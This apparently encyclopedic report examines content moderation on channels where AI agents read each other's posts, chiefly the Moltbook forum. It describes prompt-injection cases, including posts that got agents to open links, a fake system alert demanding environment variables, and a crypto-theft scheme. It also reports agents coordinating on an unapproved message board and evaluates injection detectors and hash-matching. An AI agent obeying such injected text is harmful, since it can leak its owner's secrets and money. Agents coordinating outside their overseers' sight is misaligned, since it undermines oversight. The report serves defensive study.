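# Content moderation for communication channels among AI agents

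## Agent channels, injected instructions and the tools of moderation

Content moderation means deciding which messages and accounts on a communication channel to remove, limit or flag. Platforms for people have done this for decades, and the same work now arises on channels read by AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that reads input, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a folder of files. It takes instructions from its owner, the person or organisation that runs it. It also reads what other agents write, and some of that text contains instructions meant to take control of the agent.

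Suppose an owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the owner's computer. The Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains that it can open and manage the files there directly. Owners send such agents to Moltbook, a forum where agents post and comment. The agent fetches the newest posts on a timer, and one of them contains a request to open a link amid ordinary forum talk. The agent opens the link, though the owner never asked for this and is probably not watching.

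Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the security company deliberately tested this with posts linking to a page that only logged visits. In less than a week, the posts led more than 1,000 agents, counted by internet address, to make over 1,600 visits from more than 70 countries. Opening a link is a mild act that many agents perform in normal browsing, and nobody tested whether the same agents would have handed over their owners' files. In the company's own laboratory trials, agents largely ignored cruder injected commands.

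### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Prompt injection means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The part of the message that carries the instruction is called the payload. The user types the payload in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection, the form that matters on agent channels, the payload is in a web page, document or forum post that the agent retrieves.

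Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that an owner's instructions and a stranger's forum post go into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the network process all of it. Labels can mark where each part begins, and the model has more or less learned to heed them, but the architecture doesn't force it to.

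In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection was. In SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the contents could never run as a command. David C argues that no such separation exists inside a language model, which only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, for example, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. He thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and that designers should focus on limiting the damage.

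In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which speaker a model's internal state assigns to a passage. They found that the assignment depends more on how the text sounds than on how it is labelled. If a command on a web page reads like something the owner would write, the model represents it much as it represents the owner's words. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model produced any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

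*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model can perfectly prevent injection attacks if it puts trusted and untrusted text through one shared representation with no enforced separation. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text feeds into the computation that steers its output. In addition, no finite training set covers the unlimited ways of phrasing the same command. Training still reduces how often attacks succeed in practice. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), models trained to rank instructions by source are at lower risk, though researchers tested this mainly on models by themselves and seldom on deployed agents.

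The proof concerns the model, but a designer can also build the separation into the system around it. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into code in a restricted language. An interpreter then tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on its use. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Willison (2026) called CaMeL the most promising direction he had seen, but said that after ten months he still knew of no convincing implementation.

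Moderation has a different purpose on agent channels because a message may make the agent reading it act. On a human platform, a bad message offends or deceives its reader, and any further harm depends on that person's judgement. On an agent channel, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, lists stolen data and drained cryptocurrency wallets among the possible results. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that reads a hidden instruction from an unknown sender and forwards its owner's private messages. That attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

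Moderators also lose user reports as a source of information. Human platforms depend heavily on these reports, but an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction will not normally file one, and its owner may find out weeks later or never. The host, meaning whoever runs the channel, sees the message but not what happens afterwards on the owner's machine. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection in a text from its success. A moderator can judge only presence from the text alone, because success depends on the reader's model and permissions. The same post can therefore be harmless to one agent and ruinous to another.

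### Who can read which channel

An agent-to-agent channel is any place where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. A moderator's options on a channel depend first on who can read it.

A public forum is the easiest case. Everyone can read the posts, including the host, outside researchers and whoever is planning the next attack.

A direct message should be visible only to the two agents, their owners and the host, but that depends on the host's competence. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that it examined Moltbook's database at the end of January 2026 and found 4,060 private conversations stored without encryption or access controls, some of them containing passwords for other services.

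Protocol messages pass between agents run by different organisations. The main standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it; another agent reads the card and sends it a task. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. There is no forum host between the two organisations. They can read the traffic, as can any gateway they place in front of their agents, but the A2A specification lets agents cooperate without seeing each other's internal state. Red Hat (2025) points out that A2A establishes an agent's identity in the web connection and not inside the message, so the recipient can know which system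 is calling without knowing where the message's text came from. In its code samples, the A2A project advises developers to treat any agent outside their control as potentially untrusted. The Agentic AI Foundation advises similar caution with the card, because its text comes from an outside party and enters the model's context.

Agents can also communicate without addressing anyone, by writing to a page or file that others will read. *Terrarium* (2025) traces the idea to the "blackboard" systems of early AI research, in which separate programs posted partial results to a common workspace. Anyone with permission can read such a page, but finding out who wrote a given line may be harder. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for groups of agents, broadcast messages carry the sender's name and a time, while the shared file store records the path, the content and two timestamps, but not the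 author. An agent that writes to an existing file overwrites what was there.

Agents also communicate through handoffs inside one company's workflow, where one agent passes part of a job to another. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes teams of coding agents that leave each other messages as files, each with a named sender, named recipients and a status that runs from open to resolved. The company can read everything and knows every account, so this channel has the best records. An agent that has read injected instructions on the open web can still carry them into the next handoff, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can stay in an agent's memory and resurface in later tasks.

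Some channels have no host. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on a shared message board nobody had approved.

### Moltbook

Much of the public evidence about agents reading one another's messages comes from Moltbook. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 27 or 28 January 2026 (sources differ), with topic communities, votes and reputation scores modeled on Reddit's. Meta bought it in March and has since set new terms for it.

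To sign an agent up to Moltbook, its owner sends it a link to a "skill" file, a page of plain-text instructions. The agent follows them, registers an account and returns a claim link, and the owner posts on Twitter to prove ownership. The file also includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", the list of things it does each time a timer wakes it. In the version Willison quoted on 30 January, the agent was to fetch another file of instructions from the site every four hours or more and follow it. Zenity Labs later found that agents woke every 30 minutes by default, and each time checked their direct messages and fetched the 15 newest posts. A post stayed in the "new" feed for five to ten minutes at most before newer ones displaced it. Taking a payload down an hour later would therefore do little to protect the agents that had woken in that window.

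Willison pointed out that this arrangement makes the host a danger too, because whoever controls the instruction file controls what thousands of agents fetch and follow. His worry was plausible, since Wiz found that anyone could edit any post on the site until its operators fixed the flaw on 1 February.

The number of agents on Moltbook depends on what one counts. The homepage listed 32,912 on 30 January and 1.5 million within days. Wiz found that the 1.5 million belonged to about 17,000 people, since a simple loop could register accounts without limit. A homepage screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows over 2.8 million. Far fewer ever wrote anything. The dataset in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers most of the forum's posts and comments up to 29 March, contains 175,036 accounts that had posted or commented. De Marzo, Marin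 and Garcia count about 185,000 active accounts in the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers over 4 million posts.

People still dispute how much of the writing came from humans. Several of the most famous posts were fakes or advertisements. As evidence that agents wrote posts themselves, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* cites the volume of posts and the experience of blogger Scott Alexander, who connected his own agent and got posts much like the rest.

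In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate from the timing of posts how many accounts were autonomous and how many were human-influenced. An agent on a timer should post at more even intervals than one that a person prompts by hand. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Li then checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall.

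That is decent evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but weaker evidence that the owners wrote the posts. The heartbeat fixes when an agent wakes, and the heartbeat file suggests posting only when there is something to share. An agent that posts on one waking in ten, at random, would have a ratio of about 0.95 with no human involved. Regular posting doesn't rule out a human author either, since, as Zenity Labs note, an owner can dictate posts word for word and schedule them at regular intervals. Li's percentages are therefore best taken as rough. For a moderator, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes, an "agent" account may be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a human's script or just a human.

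### The tools and what they assume

Platformer found Moltbook's problems mostly familiar (spam, coordinated cryptocurrency hucksters, doubtful identities), except that Moltbook tries to keep humans out while other networks try to keep bots out. That familiarity is the argument for borrowing moderation tools from human platforms. However, each tool rests on assumptions about who sends messages, what harmful messages look like and how readers respond. These assumptions need to be checked because they may not hold among agents. For example, Li observes that a decade of research on bot detection treats the distinction between humans and bots as the one that matters, which is little help where every account is supposed to be a bot.

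A content classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new message a score, and the host decides which scores lead to removal and which lead to human review. The method relies on harm being visible in the message and on future harmful messages resembling the labelled ones.

Hash-matching detects content that someone has already judged harmful. The platform computes a short code, or hash, from each upload and compares it with a list of codes for known material. Platforms use it mainly against images of child sexual abuse, with codes that still match after resizing and small edits, and companies share their lists so that each can detect material the others have found. The method depends on the same item being uploaded repeatedly.

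Clustering needs no list or labels. Software turns each message or account into a set of numbers and groups those with similar numbers, so a moderator facing 5,000 near-identical advertisements can make one decision instead of 5,000. The method relies on resemblance being meaningful, as it is on a human platform, where hundreds of strangers do not ordinarily write the same paragraph.

To detect coordination, analysts look beyond single messages for accounts that share the same links, post within seconds of one another or always turn up on the same targets. Coordination need not be malicious, since fan clubs and political campaigns coordinate too. Platforms treat it as suspicious when people acting independently would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

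Account sanctions act on the sender through warnings, posting limits, reduced reach, suspensions or bans. They deter because account holders value their accounts and replacing one takes some effort. Moltbook already had such sanctions when Zenity Labs ran its test. New accounts could post only once every two hours, and reposting identical text led to a 24-hour suspension, then a week-long one.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

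Four measures recur in the evidence on these tools. Recall is the share of harmful messages that a detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common harmful messages are. If half of 10,000 messages are harmful, a proportion typical of laboratory tests, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 4,500 and wrongly flags 250 harmless ones, so nearly 95% of its flags are correct. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory count in which 2.6% of Moltbook content carried injection payloads. At that rate, the same detector catches 234 of 260 harmful messages and wrongly flags 487 harmless ones, so about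 two in three flags are wrong.

| Harmful messages in 10,000 | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 260 | 234 | 487 | 32.5% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its precision falls because harmless messages come to make up nearly all the traffic and so produce nearly all the flags. An F1 score from a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to performance on a live forum. Recall and the false-positive rate are better guides, provided the forum's messages resemble those in the test. Li puts Moltbook's traffic on 31 January at nearly 43,000 posts. At Simula's rate, this detector would have flagged about 2,100 harmless posts that day and missed about 110 payloads.

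## Judging a message by its content

A content classifier scores a message from its text alone, and the meaning of the score depends on the examples used to train it. Two kinds of classifier are both called "guardrails", which makes them easy to confuse. A harm classifier is trained on examples of toxic or illegal content, such as threats, slurs and requests for help with a crime. An injection detector is trained on examples of text written to give a model orders. Neither can replace the other, because a polite request to forward a file isn't toxic and an insult doesn't give orders.

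### How well the detectors work

Harm classifiers and injection detectors can both score very well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems. Its test for harm classifiers had 1,400 requests: 100 in each of eleven categories, such as self-harm, privacy and cyber offences, plus 300 harmless ones. It left out borderline cases. The best system, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The injection test used two public collections of prompts. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts.

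A host can't count on a toxicity filter, even a good one, to stop payloads. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested harm classifiers and injection detectors on injections aimed at systems that fetch documents for a model to read. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small harm classifier from Meta, flagged 43.7% of the attacks and 45.9% of the harmless texts, which is no better than chance. An injection detector from the company ProtectAI caught 88.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless texts. Meta's own injection detector, Prompt-Guard-86M, caught 90.0% of the attacks but also flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts, because it misclassified ordinary how-to instructions as attacks.

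Injection detectors' scores also depend heavily on the test. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents handle at work. Two of the test sets came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulated workplaces where an agent does jobs such as paying a bill or handling a shop's customers. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each job. Liu replayed those calls without a model and recorded what the tools returned, which was all harmless because nobody had tampered with the data. Liu then planted published attack texts in the data, replayed the calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

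The table's recall figures use a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test set. The false-positive column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | False positives on AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
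| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. It gave the highest possible score to a message reporting only that a password had been updated, and at its default threshold its false alarms would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's jobs. Across all fifteen detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01. Between the two simulated workplaces, τ was 0.28, which could be chance. False-positive rates were more consistent between the workplaces, with a τ of 0.67, so a detector that raises many false alarms in one will probably do so in the other.

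Liu attributes the erratic recall to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA and 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but those attacks appeared only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside product names in τ-bench, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others, so having trained on an attack's wording did not help it detect the attack in a new context. The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on attacks planted in documents and tool outputs. It did best in both workplaces, even though Liu found none of the attacks used in either in the public injection datasets used to train it.

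None of these tests includes forum posts by agents, which are yet another setting for payloads. Suppose a forum gets 43,000 posts in a day and 2.6% carry payloads. A false-positive rate of 1% would then produce about 420 false alarms. A detector with Horizon-Labs' recall on AgentDojo would catch around 920 of the 1,120 payloads, and about two in three flags would be correct. With PIGuard's recall, it would catch 23, and 19 in 20 flags would be wrong. A host can't predict from published scores which of these outcomes to expect, so it would have to label a sample of its own posts and test the detector on them. Even that test would overstate the detector's performance, because senders can adapt to a detector, which Liu's fixed attacks did not do.

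### Can one verdict serve every reader?

The case for using content classifiers on agent channels assumes that harm is visible in a message's text and that the same text is harmful to every reader. If a message harms only some readers, no single verdict can be right for all of them. On human platforms, a death threat meets both conditions well enough.

Some messages to agents are easy to judge by their content, though others are much harder. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a Moltbook post that posed as a system alert and told agents to reply with the contents of their environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. An agent that holds no keys loses nothing by reading the post. But no honest poster has a reason to write it, so a host can remove it for everyone without blocking honest posts.

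Security warnings are hard to judge by content. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an attack on Moltbook that started with an emotional post, in which an agent complained of abuse by its owner and offered to leak the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. The same account's other threads contained injected instructions for transferring cryptocurrency. Some agents recognised the scheme and posted comments that analysed it and told others not to process the post. A useful warning has to describe the attack, so it shares much of the attack's vocabulary. A detector that reacts to vocabulary will flag both, and the forum will lose one of the few signals it gets from readers. Leaving every warning up may also be unsafe, because an agent might obey malicious instructions that an honest warning quotes in full. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker more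 by how the text sounds than by its label.

By contrast, the emotional post in that scheme gives the reader no orders on its own, so a detector that scores one post at a time will find little in it, even though it is meant to bring victims to the payload. Zenity Labs also saw other bait. Some posts collected votes by announcing that they would become popular, which agents took at face value. Others discussed machine awakening and drew many replies, possibly because OpenClaw's default personality file describes an agent as "becoming someone". Zenity Labs did not establish that any of these attacks succeeded. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) deals specifically with accounts that hide a harmful aim behind harmless posts.

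Honest installation guides are harder still to judge, because they consist of commands to download and run software. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* explains that Moltbook's own setup files include instructions for agents to use curl, a command-line program for exchanging data with web addresses. A researcher at the security company posed as an agent and got three immediate replies to a post, all spam. One was a request to install a package to join a church, and another was a request to run curl to look at a marketplace. Both have the same form as Moltbook's own instructions. The difference is what the software does once it runs, which a classifier can't learn from the message. Tenable also reports that some of the skill collections agents advertised on Moltbook contained malware.

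Detectors may be reacting to a text's formatting rather than to the commands in it. Liu also tested the detectors on excerpts from README files, the documents that introduce a program and usually explain how to install it. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the excerpts, but only 5.6% after Liu removed formatting such as tables, badges and links, so most of its false alarms had come from the formatting.

Some requests are harmful only if the reader holds something of value. The cryptocurrency instructions, for example, could take money only from an agent with access to a wallet. The host can still remove them for everyone, as with the fake system alert. Innocent-looking questions are harder to moderate. Tenable's researcher invited agents to an interview and asked about their favourite forum and their owner's favourite colour. Some of the replies were spam, but others were genuine, and a few of those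 gave owners' names or details of their lives. Other agents on the forum discussed the hardware and software they used. Each detail is fairly harmless, but someone could combine them into a profile of the owner. A rule strict enough to protect the most talkative agent from such questions would also remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

One response is to give the classifier the user's request along with the message. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports that a detector that also received the user's question had 10.6 percentage points higher recall than ProtectAI and less than half as many false positives. Liu's results are less encouraging. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and asked whether a tool's output was trying to make the assistant do something else. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught between 54%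 and 78% of the injections in the two simulated workplaces, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Liu also gave the request to Sheltron, a small detector with an input slot for it. Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, though its makers had not documented this use and may not have trained it for this.

Nearly every detector Liu tested also missed injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which had trained on similar texts, caught 93% of those in BIPIA, but the next best detector caught only 39%. Requests to upvote a post or follow an account, which are common on Moltbook, are probably similar.

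A forum host can't easily supply the missing context, because it serves the same post to thousands of agents without knowing what each is working on.

### Nine days of attacks on Moltbook

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for attacks in nine days of Moltbook activity, from 28 January to 5 February, covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It found that 28.7% of posts fell under a broad scheme of six safety themes, including security, ethics and machine consciousness. A narrow attack detector, which matched the text against fixed patterns for seven types of attack, found 15,915 instances. That is 3.3% of all posts and comments, though the paper gives about 4%.

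Of these instances, 61.5% were API injection, the paper's term for commands to call a website's programming interface. Another 31.9% were social engineering, which persuades or deceives the reader, and 3.7% were prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks on agents are social rather than technical.

The percentages don't show that, because they count attempts regardless of whether any agent obeyed. The paper also uses "prompt injection" in an unusually narrow sense. Most researchers apply the term to any command posted in the hope that agents will read and run it, whether or not the command calls a programming interface. Together, API injection and prompt injection come to 65.2%, about twice the share of social engineering.

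Pattern matching is also unreliable in the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues' example of prompt injection is a post titled "The Scoreboard is Fake", which described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included working code to exploit it. They call it both a bug report and an attack tutorial. A willing reader could do harm with the code, but the post as they describe it is closer to a security warning than to an attempt to hijack its readers. Their example of hidden instructions is a post that asked any agent processing the concealed text to reply with a code word, apparently to find out which agents would. A pattern for interface commands may also match an agent explaining how to post on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword methods may overcount or undercount attacks.

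The paper also reports that, on average, attack posts scored 309.3 points against 51.3 for normal posts and drew 8.0 comments against 3.8. A handful of posts may account for much of the gap in scores. The four highest-scoring posts, which the paper classes as social engineering, had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each. If the average for attack posts includes all four, they contribute at least 174 of its 309 points. The scores themselves are doubtful because "The Scoreboard is Fake" came with code for abusing the voting system.

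The replies to attack posts give some support to the view that soft attacks work better, though the comparison of 31.9% with 3.7% does not. Of these replies, 4.9% complied and 7.5% warned others or reported the post, while 17.0% treated it as an interesting philosophical position. Votes on the forum are also consistent with this view. Jiang and colleagues found that upvotes outnumbered downvotes by more than a hundred to one in the most popular communities, yet a post that dared agents to run a command was among the ten most downvoted on the site. Zenity Labs likewise found that agents ignored crude commands and followed links in posts that read like normal discussion. This is a problem for content classifiers, because the posts most likely to persuade agents look the least like attacks.

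### Why estimates of harmful content differ

Published estimates of how much of Moltbook is harmful range from about 1% to nearly 30%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

The 28.7% figure in *Agents in the Wild* is based on topic, so it includes both an agent musing about its own consciousness and one recommending a security fix.

Other researchers judged posts by their manner as well as their intent. Jiang and colleagues had a language model label 44,376 posts on a five-level scale. It rated 73.01% safe, 8.41% edgy, 10.44% toxic, 6.71% manipulative and 1.43% malicious, a level that covers scams, theft of secrets and similar acts. The top three levels add up to 18.6% of posts. This is close to the result in *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), which found 18.28% harmful and 1.48% malicious in a larger sample. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026)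 cites Jiang and colleagues as finding that 27% of posts were harmful, but that figure includes the edgy posts, which they define as provocation without harm.

Tone is hard to label consistently. When two trained annotators independently rated 100 posts for Jiang and colleagues, their agreement on toxicity was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.75 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. The impression of tone also depends on the instrument. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran sentiment and emotion classifiers over 232,000 posts. Two-thirds came out neutral, and anger was the leading emotion in only 63 posts. A calm forum isn't necessarily safe, though, because manipulation and fraud don't need to sound angry.

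The labelling method affects the results even when the definitions stay the same. *Form Without Function* (2026) applies the scale of Jiang and colleagues to 2.49 million posts and comments. Its method converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, then assigns the label of the most similar group of already labelled posts. It labelled 27.6% of items toxic or worse and 7.2% malicious, five times the original share. Part of the increase may be real, since the data runs into March and consists mostly of comments. But the method uses 20 reference groups for every label, however rare, which could easily inflate the share of rare labels.

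The narrowest counts are of instructions addressed to agents. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) found such instructions in 506 of 19,802 posts from Moltbook's first days, which is the 2.6% that Li cites. The account it names as the main offender mostly wanted upvotes and followers. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a master's student's study, reports a much higher rate, 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments. Keane searched for keywords and counted advertising as injection, along with phrases used to make a model play a character. These two categories made up 82% of the injections in his first, smaller sample. Keane gives that sample's injection rate as 18.85% and attributes the later fall to a single very active account. But his counts for the sample, 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, give 8.8%, so the rate did not fall.

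| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Posts on safety-related themes | 28.7% |
| *Form Without Function* | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts and comments | 27.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.6% |
| Keane | Posts and comments with injection keywords, including advertising | 10.07% |
| *Form Without Function* | Malicious posts and comments | 7.2% |
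| Zhang and colleagues | Attack patterns in posts and comments | 3.3% |
| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with instructions to agents | 2.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Malicious posts | 1.43% |

The figures at the bottom of the table are the most relevant to a host planning for injected instructions, but even those are approximate. A scam can be malicious without containing a payload, and some annotators would not call a hidden request for upvotes malicious, even though it is a payload. The labels from the language model that Jiang and colleagues used also differed from their human annotators' labels on about 8% of the posts in a check, several times the share the model labelled malicious.

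The choice of figure affects how many flags a host expects to be correct. With the detector from the earlier example, which has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a host that believed 28.7% of posts were attacks would expect 88% of its flags to be correct. If the true share is 1.43%, about 21% of them will be correct.

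## Matching messages against known attacks

A content classifier has to evaluate every message from scratch, even when the same attack is posted a thousand times. Hash-matching software finds the repeats by comparing codes computed from the messages, so each attack needs to be judged only once, and a person can take the time to do that carefully.

The type of code determines how much an item can change before the match fails. An exact hash matches only identical copies. A perceptual or fuzzy hash also matches edited copies, and a semantic fingerprint is meant to match different wordings of the same meaning.

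### Images, videos and shared lists

An exact hash is a fixed-length code that a function such as MD5 or SHA-256 computes from a file of any size. Identical files always get the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes these hashes as having very high precision and low recall. A match almost certainly means the files are the same, but an edited copy won't match.

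Perceptual hashes tolerate edits because software computes them from what an image looks like, such as its pattern of light and dark. A resized copy therefore gets a code close to the original's. Moderators choose how close two codes must be to count as a match, and a looser setting finds more edited copies but also produces more false matches. The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that gets such images taken down, began hashing them in 2015 and added 317,101 new images and videos to its list in 2025. According to its *All-time hash data*, a person views and grades every item.

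Technology companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to stop groups such as ISIS from exploiting their platforms. Its members share hashes of terrorist material without sharing the material itself. GIFCT's report for 2024 counts about 2.3 million hashes, which represent some 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Matching material isn't removed automatically, because each company applies its own rules. About 13% of the hashes are labeled with a particular attack, and nearly a third of those refer to the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, footage of which people kept re-uploading.

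Only about 200 of the 408,000 items are texts, all of them related to PDFs such as attackers' manifestos. Thorley gave the same figure in March 2023, after GIFCT began hashing PDFs with TLSH, a fuzzy hash for text. Companies therefore have long experience matching images and videos but very little matching text. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic and GitHub among seven new members, but the shared database covers only terrorist and violent extremist material, not prompt injection.

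The lack of experience with text matters because images and payloads recur for different reasons. People can crop or compress a video of a crime, but a different video wouldn't be a record of that crime, so the same recording keeps coming back nearly unchanged. A sender can replace a payload with any other text that makes the reader do the same thing.

### Exact matching on agent channels

Agent platforms already use exact hashes to check software. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that OpenClaw had begun checking the skills on ClawHub, its marketplace for add-ons, against the malware database VirusTotal. OpenClaw's maintainers say they pack each skill's files into an archive with consistent timestamps, so identical files always produce the same SHA-256 hash, and then look up the hash. If VirusTotal has no verdict, a language model analyses the whole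 package, including any instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub approves skills that the model rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily.

The lookup can only recognise a package that VirusTotal has already seen, so the model has to judge everything new. The maintainers expect the system to find known malware but warn that a carefully written prompt injection won't show up in a threat database.

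Exact matching works better for skills than for forum posts. Many agents download identical copies of a skill, but the same payload can appear in posts that otherwise differ, and each of those posts has its own hash. Exact matching would still catch the floods of identical text that some accounts posted on Moltbook.

### Do payloads recur?

On the open web, many payloads recur. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. This produced 31,206 candidates, of which 15,387 were injections after two reviewers removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless mentions.

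To see how many injections were copies, the researchers replaced variable parts such as numbers with placeholders and grouped texts that shared most of their words. The 15,387 injections fell into 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once. Among the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection at that time.

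A forum host shouldn't expect a list of 54 entries to catch 95% of attacks. The search could find only injections that contained known phrases, so it missed payloads in new wording. Much of the repetition also came from website operators putting the same text on many of their own pages. Operators had placed 78.4% of the injections, and four of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on a single site, though another appeared on 1,018. User contributions such as comments and forum posts, the closest equivalent to posts by agents, made up only 1.4% of the injections.

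The injections also differed in purpose. Most tried to disrupt, deter or identify web scrapers, and only 13 tried to extract data. The study is therefore good evidence of copying among website operators who object to scraping, but weak evidence about people who attack agents for gain.

Duplicates in research data are no better as a guide. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets of injections and found that 48.8% of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates. These were concentrated in two sources, so the share probably reflects how people compiled those datasets more than how attackers behave. Many of the records came from competitions in which participants tried to hijack a model. In two of the competitions, only about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded, so a matching list built from every attempt would consist largely of failures.

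How well a host can match messages depends on how senders produce their payloads. If a sender copies one text into many messages, exact matching can find the rest once someone identifies one. If the sender fills in a template, a few words change each time, so the host needs a fuzzy hash. But a sender can also have a language model write a new message for each reader, and those messages may share hardly any wording. An agent can write thousands of individual messages with little effort, whereas doing so on a human platform takes a lot of work.

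Khodayari and colleagues found that payloads were mostly fixed text, and they expect them to become more adaptive as agents develop. Neither they nor Damianakis and Psounis measured how many payloads senders write anew for each reader.

### From SimHash to BinaryShield

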